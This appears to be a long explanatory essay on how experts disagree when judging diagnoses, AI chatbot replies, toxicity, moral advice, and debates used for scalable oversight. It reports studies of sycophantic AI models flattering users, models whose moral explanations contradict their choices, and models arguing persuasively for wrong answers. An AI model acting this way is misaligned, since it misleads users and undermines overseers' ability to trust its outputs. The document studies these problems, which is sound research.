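American psychiatrists use a manual called the DSM, which lists the symptoms required for each diagnosis. Before the fifth edition appeared in 2013, 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada tested whether clinicians using the new criteria would agree. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis, then recorded the symptoms on a computerized checklist (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013, *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*). The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

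Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. The two radiologists who each called 30 of 100 scans diseased had a kappa of 0.52 and agreed on 20 of the diseased scans. With a kappa of 0.28 they would have agreed on about 15, and with a kappa of 0.67 on about 23. Regier and colleagues call values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", although psychiatric researchers in the 1970s considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

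Clinicians probably disagreed partly because many patients met the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose such a patient with PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another who observed the same symptoms might decide that PTSD accounts for all of them. They would then disagree about three of the four diagnoses. The third edition of the DSM had avoided many such disagreements by ranking disorders, so that major depression, for example, took precedence over generalized anxiety. Later editions dropped most of these precedence rules because they hid useful information about patients.

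Two clinicians in the field trials might also have heard different stories from the same patient. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) removed this source of disagreement by giving doctors written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose one or two of nine cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with any number of raters, was 0.48. More experienced doctors did not agree more often.

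For one case, which the researchers had written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% of the doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. The official criteria give schizophrenia priority when a patient has symptoms of both, but many doctors seem to have focused on the more conspicuous obsessions. It is unclear whether they made a mistake or used a different standard, because nobody had told them to apply the official criteria step by step.

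### Why a reliable diagnosis may not be valid

Restoring the old ranking of disorders would probably make psychiatrists agree more often, but it would not show that their diagnoses correspond to distinct illnesses. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever. Doctors can measure it reliably, but patients with a fever do not all have the same disease.

Psychiatric researchers therefore look for other evidence that a diagnosis is valid. They check whether patients who share it have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatments and have relatives with the same disorder. They also look for common laboratory findings and for a clear boundary with other disorders. Reliability still matters, because if clinicians apply a diagnosis inconsistently, the patients who receive it will be a mixed group, making any common pattern harder to find.

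The diagnosis of major depression does poorly on some of these tests, as well as on reliability. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, notes that it covers both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. Antidepressants have a more specific effect in severe cases and are much less effective when the patient is also anxious, but the criteria do not separate these groups. Even if two psychiatrists always agreed on who has major depression, we could not tell from the diagnosis which patients a drug will help.

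### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI replies

Developers often use expert ratings to train and test models that give mental health advice. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined how consistent such ratings are. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and drinking, and collected a reply to each from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute training session, three certified psychiatrists independently rated all 360 replies on eight scales from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

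The table shows each psychiatrist's average rating and the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies, rather than from differences between the raters or random error.

| Scale | ICC | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
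| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually consider an ICC below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56. Ratings differed most from the psychiatrists' average for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts (about 0.6 points) and least for replies about attention deficit disorder (0.46 points). The ICC is low partly because most replies received similar ratings, so even these modest differences between raters outweigh the differences between replies.

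On the boundaries scale, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would by chance. This can happen when raters rank the replies in opposite orders, but also when one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, they disagree every time, whereas two ratings drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time.

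Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A rated 4. In an interview, C explained that a reply earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. C considered this essential because the model has no information about how isolated users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

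Averaging, the usual remedy, does not help here because it produces a rating that matches neither psychiatrist's description of the reply. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive.

### Would adjudication help?

Specialists often settled their disagreements about retinal photographs through discussion. Jafari and colleagues give three reasons for doubting that this would work for their psychiatrists. Many people would respond that the study needed a better rubric and more training.

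The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on examples, and Jafari and colleagues worry that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgment. The worry is reasonable, but 90 minutes is not much time for eight five-point scales, and the researchers acknowledge that further training might have reduced the differences. They could test for conformity by having several panels discuss the same replies separately. If each panel reached a different consensus, agreement within a panel would be weak evidence of independent judgment.

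They also argue that the psychiatrists understood the instructions but had different clinical philosophies, so adjudication would force somebody to give theirs up. Expert C's ratings for boundaries are good evidence of this. But the rubric made the disagreement worse. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", so a reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits none of the five levels. It would work better to ask separately whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it oversteps. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first question and might agree on the second. They would still disagree about whether every reply needs a disclaimer, but a developer could see that disagreement and decide what to do about it.

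The evidence for a consistent philosophy is weaker on the other scales. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high scores on the harm scale as a sign that C saw more danger in the replies. But in their rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw less danger than A or B. If C instead read the scale backwards, that would be an ordinary mistake that training could fix.

Their last reason is that adjudication assumes there is a correct answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is the strongest of their arguments, but it does not apply to everything the psychiatrists disagreed about. B gave particular weight to empathy because a safe but cold reply may lead a user to close the chat and never seek help. A randomized trial could test that prediction for users on average, much as the student aid trial measured the effect of reminders. But a trial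 cannot determine how many users a developer should be willing to put off to prevent one from relying too heavily on a chatbot.

### Where doctors disagree in HealthBench

Three raters are too few to show how common such differences in standards are. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI reply met a particular criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion.

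Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, attributed 15.8% of the variation in these yes-or-no judgments to the criterion and 2.4% to some doctors being generally stricter than others. They could not explain the other 81.8%, which they describe as specific to the case.

Their model has no separate term for the case, so the unexplained 81.8% of the variation includes differences between replies that every doctor would recognize, as well as any disagreement between doctors. If doctors always agreed, and half the replies met each criterion, the unexplained share would be 100%.

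We can roughly separate disagreement between doctors from differences between cases. Doctors judging the same case gave different answers about 22% of the time. Since 77% of all judgments were "met", two judgments picked at random would differ about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Disagreement over the same case therefore makes up about 22/35, or 62%, of the variation. Differences between cases make up the other 38%, including the 15.8% due to the criterion.

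Fixed personal standards like Expert C's seem to explain very little of this disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each doctor to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences accounted for about half of the variation previously attributed to the criterion, and the unexplained variation stayed the same. These differences and doctors' general strictness together account for about a tenth of the total variation. HealthBench's narrower yes-or-no questions may leave less room for such differences than a five-point scale for boundaries does.

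Doctors disagreed more often when information was missing or unclear than when the only uncertainty was medical. In the conversations that another group of physicians had labeled by type of uncertainty, doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was none. Perhaps doctors readily agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is unclear, but make different assumptions about a missing medical history. Even so, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The doctor's likely specialty, the medical field and the wording of the text explained even less.

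### Comparing a model with the spread of opinion

When doctors disagree about a case, evaluators can keep all their answers and check whether a model's answers vary in the same way, instead of choosing one answer. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the question of how urgently someone needs care, which many people ask chatbots. The four possible answers are to stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

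Of the benchmark's 914 cases, 247 already had labels, and five emergency physicians from a group of 20 rated each of the rest. The researchers put 217 cases with substantial disagreement into a separate set. Agreement among the physicians (alpha) was 0.04 on that set and 0.86 on the other cases they rated. On undisputed cases with a single answer, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the right urgency level 85% of the time. When it replied in ordinary conversation, the urgency it conveyed was right only 72% of the time, and most of its errors made the problem sound less urgent than it was.

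For the disputed cases, the researchers asked each model the same question five times and compared its answers with those of the physicians. One measure was how many levels the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the physicians'. Suppose two physicians say "within weeks", two say "within 48 hours" and one says "now", while the model says "within 48 hours" every time. Two of the model's five answers would have to move down one level and one would have to move up one, so the distance is 3/5, or 0.6. The 12 models' average distances were between 0.82 and 0.96, and their answers generally varied less than the physicians'.

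This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Asking one model five times is more like asking one physician five times than asking five physicians, and a physician with firm views would also give less varied answers than a panel. Even a second panel of five physicians would not match the first exactly. It might be better to ask the model to predict how physicians would split in their answers.

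Linzmayer and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain each dispute and choose an answer. A physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases. The reviewer rated the model's explanation of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in every case, but agreed with its answer in only 10 and with the panel's middle answer in only 6. This suggests that people can agree on why a case is difficult and still disagree about what the patient should do.

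### Telling an error from a different standard

An evaluator can investigate a disagreement by checking whether the experts converge when they have more information, more time or a more precise question. It helps to show each expert some cases twice first, because disagreement between experts who often contradict themselves is weak evidence that their standards differ. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread biopsies with abnormal but not cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Neither the mental health study nor HealthBench showed experts the same case twice, so it is impossible to know how much of the disagreement came from individual experts being inconsistent.

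If experts disagree because they filled gaps differently, more information should reduce the disagreement. Expert B said that raters had to imagine the person receiving each reply and might imagine different people. Telling raters the user's age, history and access to care would show how much this mattered. In psychiatry, the missing information may appear only over months. The DSM-5 field trials relied on single interviews, so they did not test whether clinicians agree more as they get to know a patient.

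More time helps when an expert has missed something, like a faint dot in a retinal photograph. The experts can exchange reasons and then rate the case again in private to reduce the pressure to conform.

Standardized questions seem to make psychiatric diagnoses more consistent, though some disagreement remains. Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, combined studies of interviews that use such questions and found an average kappa of 0.65 for mental disorders other than substance use. That is much higher than the field trials' figure for depression, but the studies involved different patients and disorders.

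It is often most useful to ask experts for their prediction and their decision separately. Suppose two doctors read a message about chest pain, and one recommends the emergency department while the other recommends an appointment tomorrow. If both put the chance of an emergency at 3%, but one sends people to the hospital once the chance reaches 2% and the other waits until 5%, they have different standards. If they put the chance at 1% and 10%, they disagree about a fact, and outcomes for similar patients could show whose estimate is closer. Where no such outcomes exist, as with many of the coma patients, experts may never agree, even though they are answering the same factual question.

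When the experts do have different standards, an evaluator can score the model under each one. A reply that recommends professional help but never mentions that it comes from an AI would pass under Expert A's standard and fail under Expert C's. Reporting both results lets whoever is responsible for deploying the model choose the standard.

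## Rule-breaking, offensive speech and moral advice: evaluating value judgments

The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed partly because they held different standards. But people who share a standard can also give different answers when an evaluator changes the question. Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. People may answer "Is this dog large?" and "Does this dog break the rule?" differently, even though the second answer seems to follow from the first.

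In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed that it makes a considerable difference. They invented four simple codes, covering clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or short texts, and two groups of online workers judged them, with 20 people from each group looking at every item:

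- The first group did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of them.
- The second group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then picked the features that justified their answer.

The first group's answers produced more violations. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. The gap was widest where the features were debatable. The two groups differed significantly on 63% of the meals with disputed features, compared with 38% of all the meals.

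Part of the gap could arise because judging three features gives people more chances to make a mistake than judging the rule directly. If people have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting each of three absent features, 27% of them will report at least one. But in a separate check, people who judged the features before the rule did not answer significantly differently from people who judged the rule first. Missing context doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap remained when the researchers told people who judged only the features that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school.

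Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a dog counts as large. The best answer is "large" if both kinds of error are equally bad. But if a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, they should report a violation only when the chance is above two thirds, so at 60% they should answer "no violation". On this explanation, neither group is making a mistake.

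The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against the second group's judgments. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more likely to flag violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding errors to 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from throwing away at least half of the data.

A developer with only feature labels would not notice this, just as routine accuracy checks did not reveal the problem with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. The wording of the question is therefore part of the reference standard, as is the choice of raters.

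Balagopalan and colleagues consider the second question the right one for a system that will decide whether someone has broken a rule. That is reasonable if the system is meant to replace people who make such decisions, but it doesn't show that the more lenient answers are better. People might be more lenient toward some groups than others, and the workers in this experiment were judging invented rules with nothing at stake.

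### How a majority label erases a minority view

People can disagree about whether a comment is offensive even when they all answer the same question. Developers usually ask several people to rate each comment and keep the majority's answer as the label. This works well if raters differ because of random mistakes, but badly if a smaller group consistently sees something the others don't.

Suppose 100 comments each contain a coded insult to a minority that makes up 30% of the raters. Every minority member finds the comments offensive, and nobody else does. If five randomly chosen raters vote on each comment, the majority will label about 16 of the 100 offensive. With 15 raters per comment, that falls to about 5. Adding raters normally makes labels more reliable, but here it does so by removing the minority's view almost completely. A model that labels all 100 comments inoffensive will be about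 95% accurate against the 15-rater labels, even though every minority member finds all 100 offensive.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, found a milder version of this pattern in a dataset of online comments that raters had scored for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. They trained a standard model that makes one prediction per comment and compared its predictions with individual raters' scores. Its average error was 0.83 points for Asian raters and 1.12 points for Black raters.

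One alternative is to predict the full distribution of answers, such as "30% of people will find this offensive". But that 30% could be people scattered across the population, or it could include every member of a minority the comment insults. A platform that wants to treat these cases differently needs to know who objects as well as how many.

Gordon and colleagues therefore built a system that lets its user choose whose judgments count:

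1. The user fills 12 jury seats by describing the people who should sit in them, for example by gender, race or political affiliation.
2. A model that has learned from each rater's past answers predicts how individual raters who fit those descriptions would score a new comment.
3. The system averages the 12 predicted scores, then repeats this with many other juries of the same composition.
4. It reports the middle result and shows how the jurors split.

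Under the researchers' formula, a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average score is above 1. If minority jurors would give the coded insult a 3 and everyone else would give it a 0, the average is 0.75 with three minority jurors, so the comment passes, but 1.25 with five, so it counts as toxic. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which in this example is replacing two jurors.

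The predictions were fairly good. The average error for individual raters fell from 0.90 with the standard model to 0.61, and was nearly the same for Black raters (0.65) and Asian raters (0.62). A version given only each rater's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the raters in the dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

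Evaluators can check whether the system predicts a juror's answer correctly, but no data can show that a particular jury is the right one. With a majority label, the answer depends on whoever happened to rate the comments. In jury learning, a named person chooses the jurors and can be asked to defend that choice, but could also pick jurors to get a verdict they already wanted. The system has less data to learn from when a group is small, as with the 54 raters who were conservative Hispanic men. The jurors also never talk to one another, so no one can explain a coded insult to a juror who misses it.

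### When one rater accepts two answers

A single person may also think that more than one answer is defensible. A rater who can see a comment as either a crude joke or an insult still has to tick "toxic" or "not toxic". In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues examine how this forced choice affects evaluations of AI judges, which are language models that developers use to grade the output of other models. Developers usually choose an AI judge by how often it agrees with the majority of human raters.

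Suppose 30 of 100 people call a comment toxic and 70 call it not toxic. All 70 may think "toxic" would be an unreasonable answer. Or 40 of them may consider both answers reasonable and have chosen "not toxic" only because they had to pick one, in which case 70 of the 100 people accept "toxic" as a reasonable description, not 30. A platform that removes comments when at least half of people would accept that description should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, but the recorded answers are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the form has an option for every combination of answers that someone might accept, such as "both are reasonable".

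The problem is worse if people and AI judges resolve doubtful cases in opposite directions. A person who accepts both answers might usually tick "not toxic", while an AI judge that gives both answers equal support might usually output "toxic". They would seem to disagree even though their assessments are the same.

The researchers tested five older language models on real comments. One option for human raters had combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers tried several assumptions about how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the AI judges made the same decision as the human raters about whether to remove a comment.

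| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Agreement with the majority label favors Claude Sonnet 3.5 whatever share we assume, because the label does not change. But if the share is 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 does about a third worse than Mistral Small. Mistral Small may still not be judging the comments well, because its figures are what we would expect from a model that calls almost every comment toxic. Such a model looks terrible if few comments qualify for removal and perfect if they all do.

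Developers have to choose a jury, but they can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding a "both" option. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item on a form that let raters choose more than one answer was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three ratings on a form that didn't.

### How good moral advice seems

Researchers have mostly evaluated AI advice on moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair, by asking people how good the advice seems. Unlike a forum moderator, someone facing such a question has no set of rules to consult.

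In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate explanations of why certain actions were wrong or acceptable, without telling them who had written the explanations. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those of human writers. But the human writers were undergraduates, and the study used only ten pairs of texts. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

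Later studies compared AI advice with that of a stronger adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Dillion and co-authors (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice above his on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. They therefore tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas published after its release. They also gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, to reduce the effect of style.

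The raters included 100 members of the public, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Their ratings of the two sources' advice on a seven-point scale of usefulness did not differ significantly. When raters had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, and the result is compatible with a true preference from about 34% to 75%.

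In a second experiment with 642 people, participants chose GPT-4's advice 53.7% of the time when its source was hidden and 46.8% of the time when it was shown. The texts were the same, so the label alone lowered that share by about seven percentage points. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) also found in *A moral Turing test* that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had written them. That result is harder to interpret because the participants were guessing the source. Some may have decided that a machine wrote a judgment because they disliked it.

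These studies show that people find AI advice as useful as that of the well-known columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah, and perceived usefulness affects whether they will use it. The studies don't show that either source's advice is right, because a reader's rating depends on the style, the supposed author and how the advice makes the reader feel, as well as on the content.

Moral advice from AI can be a serious problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, 51% of the responses from 11 AI models stated that the poster was not at fault.

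The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering model rated its replies 9% higher in quality. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship. If developers choose between models by users' ratings, they will tend to choose the flattering one.

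Whether its advice was worse is unclear. The forum's verdict is a majority label from a group whose norms Cheng and colleagues describe as probably American, and no one had judged the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The harm may also be smaller than it looks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a separate experiment with 1,099 people, in which a single conversation with a flattering model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

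In the same paper, 500 people tried three kinds of AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best. Those who preferred a model that challenged them were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. These results suggest that evaluators would learn more by asking about comfort and objectivity separately than by asking only which reply is better, as they usually do.

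### Scoring the reasoning

Researchers have also tried to grade the reasoning in a model's answer rather than the overall impression it makes. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, gives reasons for them, reaches a coherent judgment and recognizes when it needs more information. The MoReBench benchmark contains 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should include, and an AI judge checks which of them a model's answer contains.

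Leading models covered only about 70% of the philosophers' points in a sample of these cases. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this understates the models' ability, because a sensible answer does not mention everything that might matter. When they asked the models to list points, as the philosophers had, the models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists did not meet the benchmark's requirement that points be general enough. Rewriting the lists to meet it raised the models' original scores by an average of 18 points.

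A low score can therefore come from a fault in the reference standard rather than in the answer. But the new measure barely separates weak models from strong ones. Four small, older models covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, almost as many as the best models, although their ordinary answers were much worse. Perhaps a list of common moral considerations will include most of what any philosopher writes down, whether or not the model that wrote the list can apply them to a case.

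A good explanation may also have little to do with the decision it accompanies. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared 13 models and found that nearly all their explanations used the language of abstract principle that psychologists associate with the most advanced moral thinking. In some models, the explanation did not match the chosen action.

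### What would make a moral answer right

How much this evidence should count depends on what makes a moral answer right. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, agreement is fallible evidence, as it was for the radiologists, and it counts for more when people have nothing to gain from the answer. In some past societies most free people accepted slavery, and a model scored against their verdicts would have lost points for objecting to it.

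Realists can still find errors without knowing the right answer, by checking for consistency. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether the user should pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise avoided a clear answer. If either yes or no is correct, at least 307 of the answers were wrong. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, said yes 99.2% of the time. Its answers were almost perfectly consistent, but if the correct answer is no, almost all of them were wrong.

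Consistency checks are more informative when the evaluator changes something that should not matter. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. But people disagree about what is irrelevant. In a second version of the trolley problem, the only way to save the five is to push a man to his death, and o1-mini's answer was yes only 40.1% of the time. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, may call that inconsistent, since one person dies and five are saved in both versions. Many other philosophers think that pushing someone is a different kind of act. An evaluator who treats the two cases as equivalent has taken a side in that dispute. Changing the order of the answer options is less contentious, because hardly anyone thinks that the order matters morally.

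Other philosophers think moral correctness depends on the attitudes of an individual or a community. On this view, a survey can directly measure what makes an answer right. Models don't necessarily match people's answers. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the average human ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good actions as better than people did and bad actions as worse, which a correlation does not reveal.

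The evaluator must still decide which attitudes count. Few philosophers who hold this view would rely on first reactions, because people often regret judgments they made in anger or without knowing the facts. A better test is to ask people again after they have had time to think and have heard the other side. Someone who liked a flattering reply about a quarrel might think less of it after talking to the other person. Realists have reason to use this test too, since reflection removes some but not all mistakes. But an eloquent model could talk people into a bad answer, so people should hear the best arguments on both sides, including from sources besides the model being evaluated.

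Constructivists hold that the right answer is the one a suitable procedure would produce, such as agreement among free and informed people. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the procedure included the people the decision affects, whether they knew the relevant facts and could object without being punished, and whether those who lost would accept the result as fair. Jury learning meets part of this standard by giving affected groups seats, but it only predicts what their members would say, which doesn't show that they accept the decision. Even real acceptance can mislead if people have grown used to unfair treatment or see no alternative.

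Some philosophers, such as J. L. Mackie, deny that objective moral values exist, so in their view no check can show that moral advice is objectively correct. People who agree with Mackie may still want advice that doesn't depend on the order in which the options are listed, and rules for online speech that are acceptable to the people they affect.

Acceptance matters even if the realists are right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats justifying a moral view and having the political legitimacy to act on it as separate challenges. A platform might have the correct view of a contested joke and still lack the right to impose it on millions of users who reasonably disagree. The paper cites MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate moral expertise, which learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts on training cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed,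 so a perfect score would have meant only that its advice matched its trainer's.

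## Debate between AI systems: testing weak judges on questions with known answers

The ethicist who trained MedEthEx could judge whether its advice was right by their own standard. Developers also want AI systems to do work that nobody available can judge so easily, such as planning an experiment or summarizing thousands of pages. If they reward a system for work that looks good to them, it may learn to produce work that looks good but is wrong. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot reliably judge unaided.

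Researchers usually test such a method on questions with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether it led to the right judgment. They hide the answers from the judge, who may be a person or a weak AI model. The judge gets help from a stronger model and then decides. Researchers score the method by comparing how often judges are right with and without this help. In effect, every question is a seeded case, like the 30 recovered patients in the coma study.

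In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design that became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Suppose a model answers medical questions better than most of the public but worse than doctors. Non-experts use it to answer medical questions, and doctors check the results. If the non-experts do as well as the doctors, they have found a way to get reliable answers from a model whose mistakes they could not have recognized on their own.

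In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified test of this idea. The experiment used a fixed answer key instead of experts, according to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Participants who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone or people without it. But chatting gives people little protection against a model that argues persuasively for a wrong answer.

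### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second model with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. The two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train both models to win the debate.

OpenAI illustrated the idea with the question of where to vacation. If one model recommends Alaska, a person can't easily tell whether that is the best choice. A second model then recommends Bali, and the first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The models are now arguing about how long it takes to get a passport, which the person can look up. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that models trained this way would learn to tell the truth.

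Most experiments skip the training and simply instruct existing models to debate. A typical protocol has five steps:

1. The researchers take a question with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and assign each answer to a copy of the same model.
2. Both copies write an opening argument at the same time, so neither can see the other's.
3. They read each other's arguments and write two more rounds, again at the same time.
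4. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. An AI judge does this twice, with the debaters in a different order, because AI judges often favor one position.
5. The researchers compare the judge's choices with the answer key.

Studies of debate often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always accepts it will be right 50% of the time. Consultancy is therefore easy to beat. Comparing debate with a judge who answers without help is more informative.

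### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges could not. A program marked any quotation that matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotations. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

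| Help for the judge | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered about three fifths of the accuracy lost when the judge could not read it.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, but they became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This result is useful because developers can measure persuasiveness without knowing the correct answers.

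Hidden stories favor debate, however, because the judge can reason about the story but hasn't read it. If the question is why a captain turned back, the debater with the correct answer can quote the sentence about the empty fuel tank, and the judge will understand it at once. The other debater can't invent a quotation, because quotations are checked against the story. But a person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the relevant information and still not understand it. For example, an exact quotation from a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow the quoted step.

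### When nothing is hidden

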